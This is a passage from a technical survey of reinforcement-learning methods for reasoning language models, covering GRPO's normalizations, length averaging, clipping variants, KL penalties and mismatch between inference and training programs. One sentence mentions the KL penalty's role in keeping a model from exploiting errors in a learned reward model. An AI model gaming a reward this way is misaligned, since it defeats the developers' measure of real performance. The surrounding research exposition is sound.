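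Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way of choosing a suitable step for each problem. Their argument concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the objective changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, the gradient is a reliable guide only for a short distance, so steps should be small. They analyse a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and assume that each problem has exactly one right answer. For the success rate $J_i$ on problem $i$, they prove that the curvature within reach of one update satisfies

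$$\|\nabla^2 J_i\|\le \tfrac52\,X^2\,\sigma_i,$$

where $X$ is a constant that bounds the size of the model's features. When $\sigma_i$ is small, the objective is flatter and a larger step is safe. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ provides that larger step.

They then show that GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same method without the division if the average $\sigma$ over problems and training steps is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet because $\sigma$ can be at most 0.5. But the proof compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't establish which method is faster in a given run. It also assumes that the gradients of different problems are orthogonal, so that training on one problem leaves the others unchanged. Ge and colleagues found that this assumption was nearly true at the start of a real run and less so later.

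Their experiments are more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K three times with each rule. One rule was batch-level normalization, which the group-baseline version of REINFORCE++ uses. It scales every problem in a batch by the same factor, so it adjusts the overall scale without favouring very hard or very easy problems. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

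| Divide the advantage by | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in the group | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Spread in the batch | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| Nothing | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

All three rules used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the comparison did not favour GRPO. GRPO's lead of 2.1 to 4.2 points over no division is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 1.8-point lead over batch-level normalization on the harder part of GSM8K is less certain with only three runs.

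The advantage disappeared in a larger test. Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 MATH problems, 68% of which it could already solve, and measured its accuracy on the same problems. Group-level normalization scored 85.9%, batch-level normalization 85.4% and no division 86.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. They attribute the tie to the unsolved problems, which were too few and too similar in difficulty to leave much to reweight. On a harder training set, the same model scored about 6 points higher on a held-out competition benchmark with the division than without it, but they trained only once with each rule.

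Training can also keep the division and cancel its effect on the objective by picking each problem with a probability proportional to its $\sigma$. The average update then points towards higher plain accuracy again. This method scored 87.1% in the 256-problem test, one point above no division. On the whole, these results are evidence against calling the division a mistake, since removing it lowered accuracy at the smaller scale and made no measurable difference in the repeated runs at the larger one.

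### Why longer wrong answers cost less

GRPO also divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer. If two wrong answers to the same problem have 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, they have the same advantage, but each token of the longer one is penalized a tenth as much as each token of the shorter one. Among right answers, each token of a shorter answer receives more reinforcement.

The formula for the policy gradient shows what this encourages. Averaging within each answer turns the update into the gradient of

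$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{r-\bar r}{|o|}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $|o|$ is the answer's length, and $\bar r$ is the group mean, held fixed. If $\bar r$ is 0.25, a wrong answer contributes −0.00025 at 1,000 tokens and −0.000025 at 10,000, so a policy can raise the total by making its failures longer. It can also raise the total by making its successes shorter.

This effect is limited because an answer's success is uncertain while the policy is generating it. If the policy succeeded 25% of the time at every length, the pressures towards shorter and longer answers would cancel exactly, since $0.25\times0.75-0.75\times0.25=0$ whatever the divisor. The pressure towards length appears when an answer is already likely to fail, for instance after it has begun to repeat itself, because continuing then reduces the penalty per token.

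Researchers describe the net effect differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues emphasized that wrong answers grow longer, whereas Liu and colleagues at Alibaba warned of a possible bias towards brevity. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance in GRPO, so the effect on training is minor. It predicts a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

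GRPO did not introduce the division by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training text has the same number of tokens, so dividing by that number is harmless.

### Four ways to average

The alternatives differ in how much weight they give each token's loss. The last column of the table uses an example batch of two problems with two answers each. One answer to the first problem has 10,000 tokens, and the other three answers have 1,000 each. The column shows the 10,000-token answer's share of the total weight before multiplying by the advantages. $P$ is the number of problems, $G$ is the number of answers to each, and $L$ is a constant.

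| Average | Weight of a token in answer $i$ | Share of the longest answer |
|---|---|---|
| By answer (GRPO) | $1/(PG\,\lvert o_i\rvert)$ | 25% |
| By problem (DAPO's published formula) | $1/(P\times\text{tokens in the group})$ | 45% |
| By token over the batch | $1/(\text{tokens in the batch})$ | 77% |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | $1/(PGL)$ | 77% |

Dr. GRPO sets $L$ to a fixed number such as the maximum answer length. The loss then sums over tokens as the policy gradient does, differing only in scale. Because Dr. GRPO also doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, it is equivalent to RLOO with PPO's clipping, up to a constant factor. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives the same relative weights within a batch, but the divisor changes from one batch to the next, so each token's weight falls tenfold if answers become ten times longer during training.

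ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) independently introduced token-level averaging a few days before Dr. GRPO appeared. It reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, which averaging by answer penalized too weakly. Length and entropy then rose in an unhealthy way. Token-level averaging was also meant to help the policy learn more from good long answers. DAPO kept the division by $\sigma$, so it made only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes, the one concerning length.

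Token-level averaging raised DAPO's score on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance on 30 problems, even with 32 answers to each. The recipe already penalized overlong answers, so there may have been less left to fix. The developers acknowledged the small gain and valued the change mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in answer length healthier.

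The choice between averaging by answer and averaging by token should matter more in *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to choose between a brief and a long mode of reasoning. The method averages by token because averaging by answer would weaken the training signal for each token in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, raises the opposite concern, that long answers dominate the batch under token averaging. Both descriptions are correct, because a long answer can have the same total weight as a short one only if each of its tokens has less.

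### What Dr. GRPO gained

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH and testing it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but levelled off in length under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. A second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, gave similar results.

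Accuracy was about the same, so the demonstrated gain was shorter answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues claimed better token efficiency with reasoning performance maintained. Shorter answers are still useful because generating answers takes most of the computation in training. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Removing the length division is the more likely cause of the shorter answers, because that division acts on length directly.

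The best-known number from the work, 43.3% on AIME 2024, comes from a different run, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH questions of levels 3 to 5 for 27 hours on eight A100 processors. There was no matching GRPO run, so the score does not measure what Dr. GRPO added. Prompt format also had a large effect on this model. Before any reinforcement learning, it averaged 26.5% over the five benchmarks with the format used in training and 38.2% with no format. Training raised the average to 51.4%, but nearly half of the gain over 26.5% was available without training, by removing the format.

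The model trained with Dr. GRPO also led other 7-billion-parameter models only because of its AIME score. PRIME-Zero-7B, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 48.0% on the same benchmarks. It scored 16.7% on AIME, solving eight fewer problems than the Dr. GRPO model. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 55.9%, against 53.5% for the Dr. GRPO model.

### Later tests of the length bias

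Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that the length bias might explain part of why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. If the bias had been strong, wrong answers should have grown more than right ones. In the paper's measurements on 500 MATH questions, both grew about eightfold. Right answers averaged 621 characters before reinforcement learning and 4,965 after it, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. This is only a rough check, because the figures exclude answers cut off at the length limit and the problems the model still got wrong after training were probably harder.

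Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, changed only the averaging rule and kept the rest of DAPO's recipe, including the division by $\sigma$. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps. They also tested their own rule, which averages over tokens separately within the right and the wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, first at the best point in training and then at the last step.

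| Model and training data | By answer | By token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The peak accuracies from averaging by answer and by token differed by at most 1.3 points, and neither method won consistently. By the end of training, token averaging had lost more accuracy in all four settings and finished behind averaging by answer in three. DAPO reported the opposite about stability. But the answers here were shorter, with a limit of 2,048 tokens for the larger model and 8,192 for the smaller one, compared with 20,480 in DAPO. Huang and colleagues also give only one figure per setting and don't report the variation between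 runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Their explanation for the late losses starts with the advantages in a group, which add up to zero. The push towards right answers and the push away from wrong ones are therefore equally strong when every answer has equal weight. Giving every token equal weight instead makes each push grow with the average length of the answers behind it, so if wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, the push away from them is twice as strong. In the runs with the larger model, wrong answers were longer. The training loss drifted far from zero under token averaging but stayed close to zero under the other two rules.

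Dr. GRPO's constant divisor has the same imbalance because it also gives every token in a group equal weight. The sum over tokens is an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, but it can still be noisy enough to destabilize training. Averaging by answer introduces some bias but balances the two pushes evenly.

Huang and colleagues expect token averaging to do better when lengths vary widely, and averaging by answer to do better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. The first condition holds for their larger model and the second for the smaller one, and the predicted rule did better in six of the eight comparisons between the two rules. Their balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings. Its largest lead was 2.2 points over averaging by answer, for the smaller model on DAPO-17k, though its peak accuracy during training was slightly lower there.

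## Limiting how far one update moves the model

The averaging rule sets how much each token's loss counts, but clipping can remove a token from the update altogether. GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO. In 2025, several developers found that it limited how much the probability of rare tokens could rise and made their models' outputs predictable too early in training. Most replacements loosen the limit or measure the size of a change differently.

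### What clipping does to one token

Leaving averaging aside, one token adds

$$M_t\,\rho_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

to the gradient, where the importance ratio $\rho_t$ acts as a weight. Clipping works through $M_t$, an on/off switch that is 0 when the ratio is above $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage or below $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one, and 1 otherwise.

Because the limits apply to a ratio, they allow likely tokens much larger changes in probability than unlikely ones. *DAPO* illustrates this with $\epsilon=0.2$. If a token had a probability of 0.01 at sampling time, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further once it passes 0.012. A token that started at 0.9 would be clipped only above 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. In DAPO's experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

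Clipping removes a token's gradient but does not cap its probability. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so nothing is clipped and a single large step can carry the rare token well past 0.012. Later updates driven by other tokens can still raise its probability, because all tokens share the same network parameters. The limit also resets with each batch, so a token that rose by exactly 20% per batch would go from 0.01 to above 0.5 in 22 batches. The rise would usually take longer, because a token gets direct reinforcement only when the policy picks it, which happens about once in a hundred tries for a 1% token.

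### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. DAPO reports that average entropy dropped quickly in its first PPO and GRPO runs, until the answers in some groups were nearly identical, which gives GRPO little training signal.

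Clipping contributes to this collapse by limiting increases in the probability of rare tokens while common ones keep growing more likely. But entropy also falls without clipping. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) showed that this happens when the tokens the policy already favours also have high advantages. It proposed restraining the update on the small share of tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly.

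They also found that a simple curve relates entropy to the test score $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The score rises as entropy falls, and it reaches its maximum of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. A run that uses up its entropy early therefore stops improving early. The curve describes runs that take no measures to preserve entropy, so it does not show that adding entropy would raise the score. A policy that picks tokens at random also has high entropy.

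### A wider upper limit

DAPO's remedy, called clip-higher, separates the two limits:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28.$$

The lower limit stays where it was because relaxing it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. With the wider upper limit, entropy stayed higher and the answers were more varied. When the developers added clip-higher to a recipe that already ignored answers cut off at the length limit, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem.

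Raising the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 makes little difference to unlikely tokens, where it matters most. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 1 instead of 0.96. The paper argues that this makes the policy's most likely tokens even more dominant.

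### Capping the weight instead of dropping the token

The Chinese company MiniMax had a related problem while training its reasoning model M1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck" often mark the point where an answer changes direction, but the base model gave them low probabilities. After the first update on a batch, their ratios were often so high that clipping excluded them from the remaining updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so clipping could exclude such a token from 15 of them. Clip-higher helped less than the developers had hoped.

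Their algorithm, CISPO, limits a token's weight and never switches its gradient off:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right].$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means that the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. With a cap of 1.28, a token whose ratio has reached 5 gets a weight of 1.28, whereas PPO would give it 0 if its advantage were positive. The general form of CISPO also has a lower bound on the weight, but MiniMax effectively switched it off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the cap as a trade-off, since it makes the average update slightly wrong but reduces noise.

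MiniMax tested CISPO on the Qwen2.5 32B base model with DAPO's training set. CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps and beat both DAPO and GRPO at an equal number of steps. This evidence comes from CISPO's own developers and covers only one model and one benchmark. MiniMax was still using CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a separate comparison in which CISPO had the best final performance.

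*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) observes that, among the tokens of right answers, the ratio gives the largest weights to those whose probability has already risen. Tokens that have fallen behind get the smallest weights, although they need the increase most, so the gap widens with each update. CISPO's cap stops the weights from growing past a limit, but tokens that have risen still get more weight than those that have fallen behind.

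### One ratio for the whole answer

Alibaba's Qwen team changed the unit to which the limit applies. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that an importance ratio corrects for the difference between two policies only on average over many samples. GRPO computes each ratio from the single token sampled at that position. In their view this adds noise that builds up over long answers and can ruin a model beyond repair. Since the reward belongs to the whole answer, their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

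$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it replaces $\rho_{i,t}$ in GRPO's objective. The team set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. These are looser than they look, since a mean ratio of 1.0004 over a 10,000-token answer makes the whole answer about 55 times as likely. Once an answer passes the limit, all its tokens drop out of the update together.

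The team trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with four updates per batch and compared GSPO with GRPO, whose clipping limits they had tuned to 0.2 and 0.27. Their training curves show that GSPO reached higher training rewards and better results on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks at equal compute. It did so despite clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

GSPO helped most with mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. In this 48-layer model, each update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO converged properly only when the team forced the new policy to use the same experts as the old one. GSPO did not need this, presumably because averaging over thousands of tokens smooths out the jumps.

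Evidence for the theory behind GSPO is weaker. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes training the same kind of model with and without the ratio as a weight, while keeping the clipping. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising because GSPO's limits keep the ratio close to 1, and a ratio of 1.0004 changes the gradient by only 0.04%. GSPO's results seem to depend instead on which answers it drops and on weighting all the tokens in an answer equally.

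### Softer limits

A few unusual tokens can push a whole answer past GSPO's limit, and training then loses the other tokens as well. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, also from the Qwen team, returned to token ratios but replaced the sharp limit with a gradual one. Their method, SAPO, gives each token's gradient the weight

$$\rho_{i,t}\;\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\,(\rho_{i,t}-1)\right).$$

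The weight is 1 when the ratio is 1, and a larger temperature $\tau$ makes it fall faster as the ratio moves away from 1. SAPO uses a higher temperature for wrong answers than for right ones because lowering the probability of one token raises that of many others. Few of those will suit the context, since the vocabulary may have hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, a report from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, proposed GPPO, which keeps the weight of a clipped token at the limit it has passed:

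$$\begin{cases}\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}) & \text{for right answers,}\\ \max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}) & \text{for wrong answers.}\end{cases}$$

The table compares the weights under each rule, using limits of 0.8 and 1.28 and a temperature of 1.

| Method | Right answer, ratio 2 | Wrong answer, ratio 0.5 | Wrong answer, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | 0 | 0 | 2 |
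| CISPO, no lower bound | 1.28 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| GPPO | 1.28 | 0.8 | 2 |
| SAPO | 1.57 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

With these settings, CISPO and GPPO treat right answers identically, but GPPO lowers the probability of tokens in wrong answers more strongly, whether that probability has already fallen or has risen. Su and colleagues argue that the policy therefore learns to avoid mistakes without having to sample them repeatedly.

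In their comparison, GPPO beat both clip-higher and CISPO on AIME 2024 and on a programming benchmark, and all three methods trained stably. As with GSPO, the evidence is a set of curves. Reinforcement learning raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 75.6% to 83.2%, but that run also used an extra imitation loss on correct answers, so GPPO may not account for the whole gain.

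Gao and colleagues report that SAPO reached higher pass@1 than GRPO and GSPO. They add that all the methods may eventually become unstable, but SAPO trained for longer before becoming unstable. They also measured more than a billion token ratios and found them tightly concentrated around 1, where all the rules in the table give almost the same weight. The choice of rule therefore directly affects only a small share of tokens.

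### Limits on the change in probability

All these rules still use a token's ratio to limit the update. Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio is the wrong measure. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) summarizes their case with two examples. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, yet the policy has barely changed. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual limits, although the policy now picks a different token a fifth of the time.

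Their method, DPPO, keeps the ratio as a weight but bases the on/off switch on the divergence $D_t$ between the old and new probabilities of all possible next tokens:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t-1)\le 0 \ \text{ or } \ D_t\le\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first condition always allows updates that bring the policy back towards its old probabilities, as PPO does. $D_t$ can be the KL divergence or the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With total variation, no token's probability can move by more than $\delta$ before the limit applies.

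Cai and colleagues chose a rule between a fixed ratio and a fixed change. To a first approximation, a token with old probability $p$ contributes $\tfrac12\,p\,(\rho-1)^2$ to the KL divergence. At the usual limit of 1.2, that is 0.016 for a token at 0.8 and 0.0002 for one at 0.01. Giving every token the same allowance leads to the limit

$$|\rho-1|\le\sqrt{\delta/p}.$$

The permitted rise in probability is then proportional to $\sqrt p$, whereas it is proportional to $p$ under ordinary clipping and constant under a total variation limit. The table shows the probability at which the upward push stops.

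| Limit | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.5 | Token at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.2 (PPO) | 0.012 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Ratio of 1.28 (DAPO) | 0.013 | 0.64 | none |
| Cai and colleagues, $\delta=0.02$ | 0.024 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Change of 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The rule's derivation leaves out the other tokens, whose combined probability must fall when one token's probability rises. Including them multiplies the divergence by at least $1/(1-p)$ for a token with probability $p$, which is about 1 when $p = 0.01$ and 5 when $p = 0.8$. Ordinary clipping is therefore even more uneven across tokens than Cai and colleagues calculate, and their rule does not fully equalize the divergence allowed for each token.

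They report relative gains over GRPO of up to 60% on AIME 2024, equivalent to going from 20% to 32%. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO still applies the same threshold to every position in an answer.

### Ratios for turns in agent training

An agent that uses tools works in turns, for example by writing a search query, reading the results and writing another query. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, apply GSPO's formula to each turn separately. If turn $k$ consists of the tokens $y^k$, its ratio is

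$$w_k=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^k\mid x,y^{<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^k\mid x,y^{<k})}\right)^{1/|y^k|}.$$

One failed run used ordinary PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on search tasks. Shortly before step 250, the ratios between new and old token probabilities became very erratic for tokens that only serve the output format. The model then increasingly stopped following the format, its tool calls failed, and its success rate collapsed. The critic's predictions also became unreliable, so the token ratios were not the only cause.

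Turn-level ratios made the success rate and gradient size more stable on the same task. The full method adds a safeguard that weakens updates when clipping suggests that the data have become unreliable. *ARLArena* (2026), a comparison of algorithms for training agents, also found that clipping by token was too fine, and identified clipping by whole sequence as a key factor in stable training over many turns.

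### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, while the KL penalty limits its drift from the reference model over the whole run. GRPO's penalty comes from training on human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* also used a learned reward model, so the original reason for the penalty still applied.

Many recipes in 2025, including DAPO, MiniMax-M1 and Klear-Reasoner, dropped the KL penalty. The DAPO paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. DAPO also checked final answers with rules, so it didn't need the penalty to keep the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. DAPO's list of stepwise gains has no entry for removing the penalty, so how much the removal changed the score is unknown.

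NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) kept the KL penalty in order to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. The starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so there was more reason to stay close to it than to a base model. Over a long run, however, the penalty grows until it blocks progress. *ProRL* therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer whenever progress stalled.

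With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but if developers keep resetting the reference to the current policy, the penalty limits only how fast it drifts. Suppose the reference model uses two methods for a problem equally often, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence multiplies the odds of the better method by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ it uses the better method 73% of the time, and with $\beta=0.01$ almost always. If training reaches the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ and the developers then reset the reference, the next optimal policy uses the better method 88% of the time, and the fifth does so over 99% of the time.

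Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of the first half of this example. If the difference in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$, a fixed penalty cannot stop the policy from concentrating on a single way of solving a problem. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly under GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative ways to solve a problem, but their proof that training causes this loss depends on strong assumptions about learning rates and answer lengths.

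Limiting the size of updates did not prevent the collapse in their runs, so they prompted the model with several different methods for each training problem and kept any one method from dominating. They report gains of up to 13.4 points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi.

### Why the advice conflicts

Some researchers recommend training mainly on tokens where the policy is uncertain, because the reasoning can change direction there. Others recommend limiting the influence of low-probability tokens, because their large, noisy gradients can overwhelm those of other tokens. The two groups of tokens largely overlap, yet researchers reported gains from both approaches. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) traces the conflict to the number of updates per batch, which was 16 in the work favouring uncertain tokens and 2 in the work limiting low-probability ones.

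Each update moves the policy further from the one that wrote the rollouts, so the ratios spread out, and they spread unevenly. For a small step, the variance of the ratio of a token with probability $\pi$ is approximately

$$\kappa^2(1-\pi)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the size of the step. The ratio of a token at 0.01 therefore varies about 99 times as widely, measured by its standard deviation, as that of a token at 0.99. Measured ratios fit the formula well, with an exponent of 1.90 where the theory predicts 2.

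After few updates, most ratios are still within the clipping limits, and unlikely tokens dominate the gradient because each has a large effect. Restraining them at this stage reduces noise. After many updates, clipping has removed a large share of the unlikely tokens, and likely ones dominate. It then makes sense to concentrate on the uncertain tokens that remain. This reversal appeared in the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO.

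The explanation also fits the history of CISPO, which MiniMax developed because clipping removed too many tokens over 16 updates per batch. With only one or two, it would have removed far fewer. The proposed remedy, ACPO, groups tokens by probability and sets each group's limits according to how widely its ratios vary. It reportedly beat DAPO and CISPO on mathematics, questions about tables and logic puzzles, with both few and many updates per batch.

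### Whether the ratio is needed at all

PPO and GRPO use the ratio both to weight the gradient and to determine when to clip. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each use in turn while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle with two updates per batch. GRPO trained about as well without the weighting but became unstable without clipping. Removing the weighting was also harmless in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO remained stable without clipping, too, for the 300 steps of the test, which they attribute to its smaller updates.

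With only one update per batch, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, the data always come from the current policy and clipping never takes effect. In this setting, GRPO improved at first but still collapsed within 800 steps, and a small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the ratio with a test that needs only the current policy. Their method, LGPO, skips an answer if the average log-probability of its tokens is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%. They base this on a calculation of the least KL divergence that results from changing one outcome's probability from $p$ to $p+\Delta$:

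$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For a change of a given size, the divergence is largest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Only very likely answers are skipped, because answers with a very low average are rare and also skipping those brought no benefit.

LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. With four updates per batch on mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0% over four benchmarks with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% and 33.0%. LGPO's lead on the smaller model comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it scored 5.8 points higher than GRPO. It scored 3.2 points lower on a benchmark of olympiad problems. The scores are best read as a tie. LGPO more clearly improved training time, which fell by about 18% compared with an implementation that recomputes the old policy's probabilities.

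The KL penalty may explain why these results appear to conflict with those of Carrino and colleagues, who removed both the ratio and clipping from GRPO without clear harm but kept the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues trained without the ratio or clipping, the run collapsed unless they added a sufficiently strong KL penalty.

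## Correcting for stale samples and numerical mismatch

Zhang and colleagues saw GRPO collapse even with one update per batch, when the data should have come from the current policy. In practice, the data rarely does, because most systems generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Many systems also keep generating while training changes the parameters, so some answers come from an older version of the policy. Clipping addresses only part of this mismatch, and in 2025 several groups traced failed runs to the part that remains.

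### Where the two programs disagree

Developers generate answers with an inference program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang. A training program, such as FSDP or Megatron, then recomputes the probability of every token to calculate gradients. In an August 2025 post, Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that the two programs' probabilities can differ greatly even with identical parameters. For certain tokens, the inference program gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0.

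The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists three ways the programs differ. They add up attention terms in different orders, the inference program often stores data about earlier tokens at lower precision, and each program merges operations differently, which changes where rounding happens.

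Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, separated this mismatch from staleness. Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the inference program's probability of a token when it wrote the answer, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the training program's probability with the same parameters. The full importance ratio is then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

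PPO and GRPO usually take both of their probabilities from the training program, so their ratio contains only the second factor. At the first update on a batch, the ratio equals 1 no matter how much the two programs' probabilities differ, and clipping does not correct the mismatch.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the training program gives every token of a 10,000-token answer a probability 0.1% higher than the inference program does. The whole answer is then $1.001^{10{,}000}\approx 22{,}000$ times as likely under the training program as under the inference program. If the errors were randomly up or down, they would mostly cancel, and the answer's probability would typically differ by only about 10%.

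The numerical differences do not cancel completely, because the inference program is more likely to pick tokens whose probability it overestimates relative to the training program. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) estimated the resulting drift, measured by KL divergence, at 0.00065 per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over 10,000 tokens that adds up to a difference of 6.5 in natural-log probability, which makes a typical answer about 700 times less likely under the training program than under the inference program. Importance ratios must still average 1 over answers sampled from the inference program, so a few answers have very large ratios.

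This is a problem for algorithms that correct each token separately. The reward belongs to the whole answer, so an exact correction needs the product of all the token ratios. Zheng and colleagues show that token-level algorithms approximate it. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$, then

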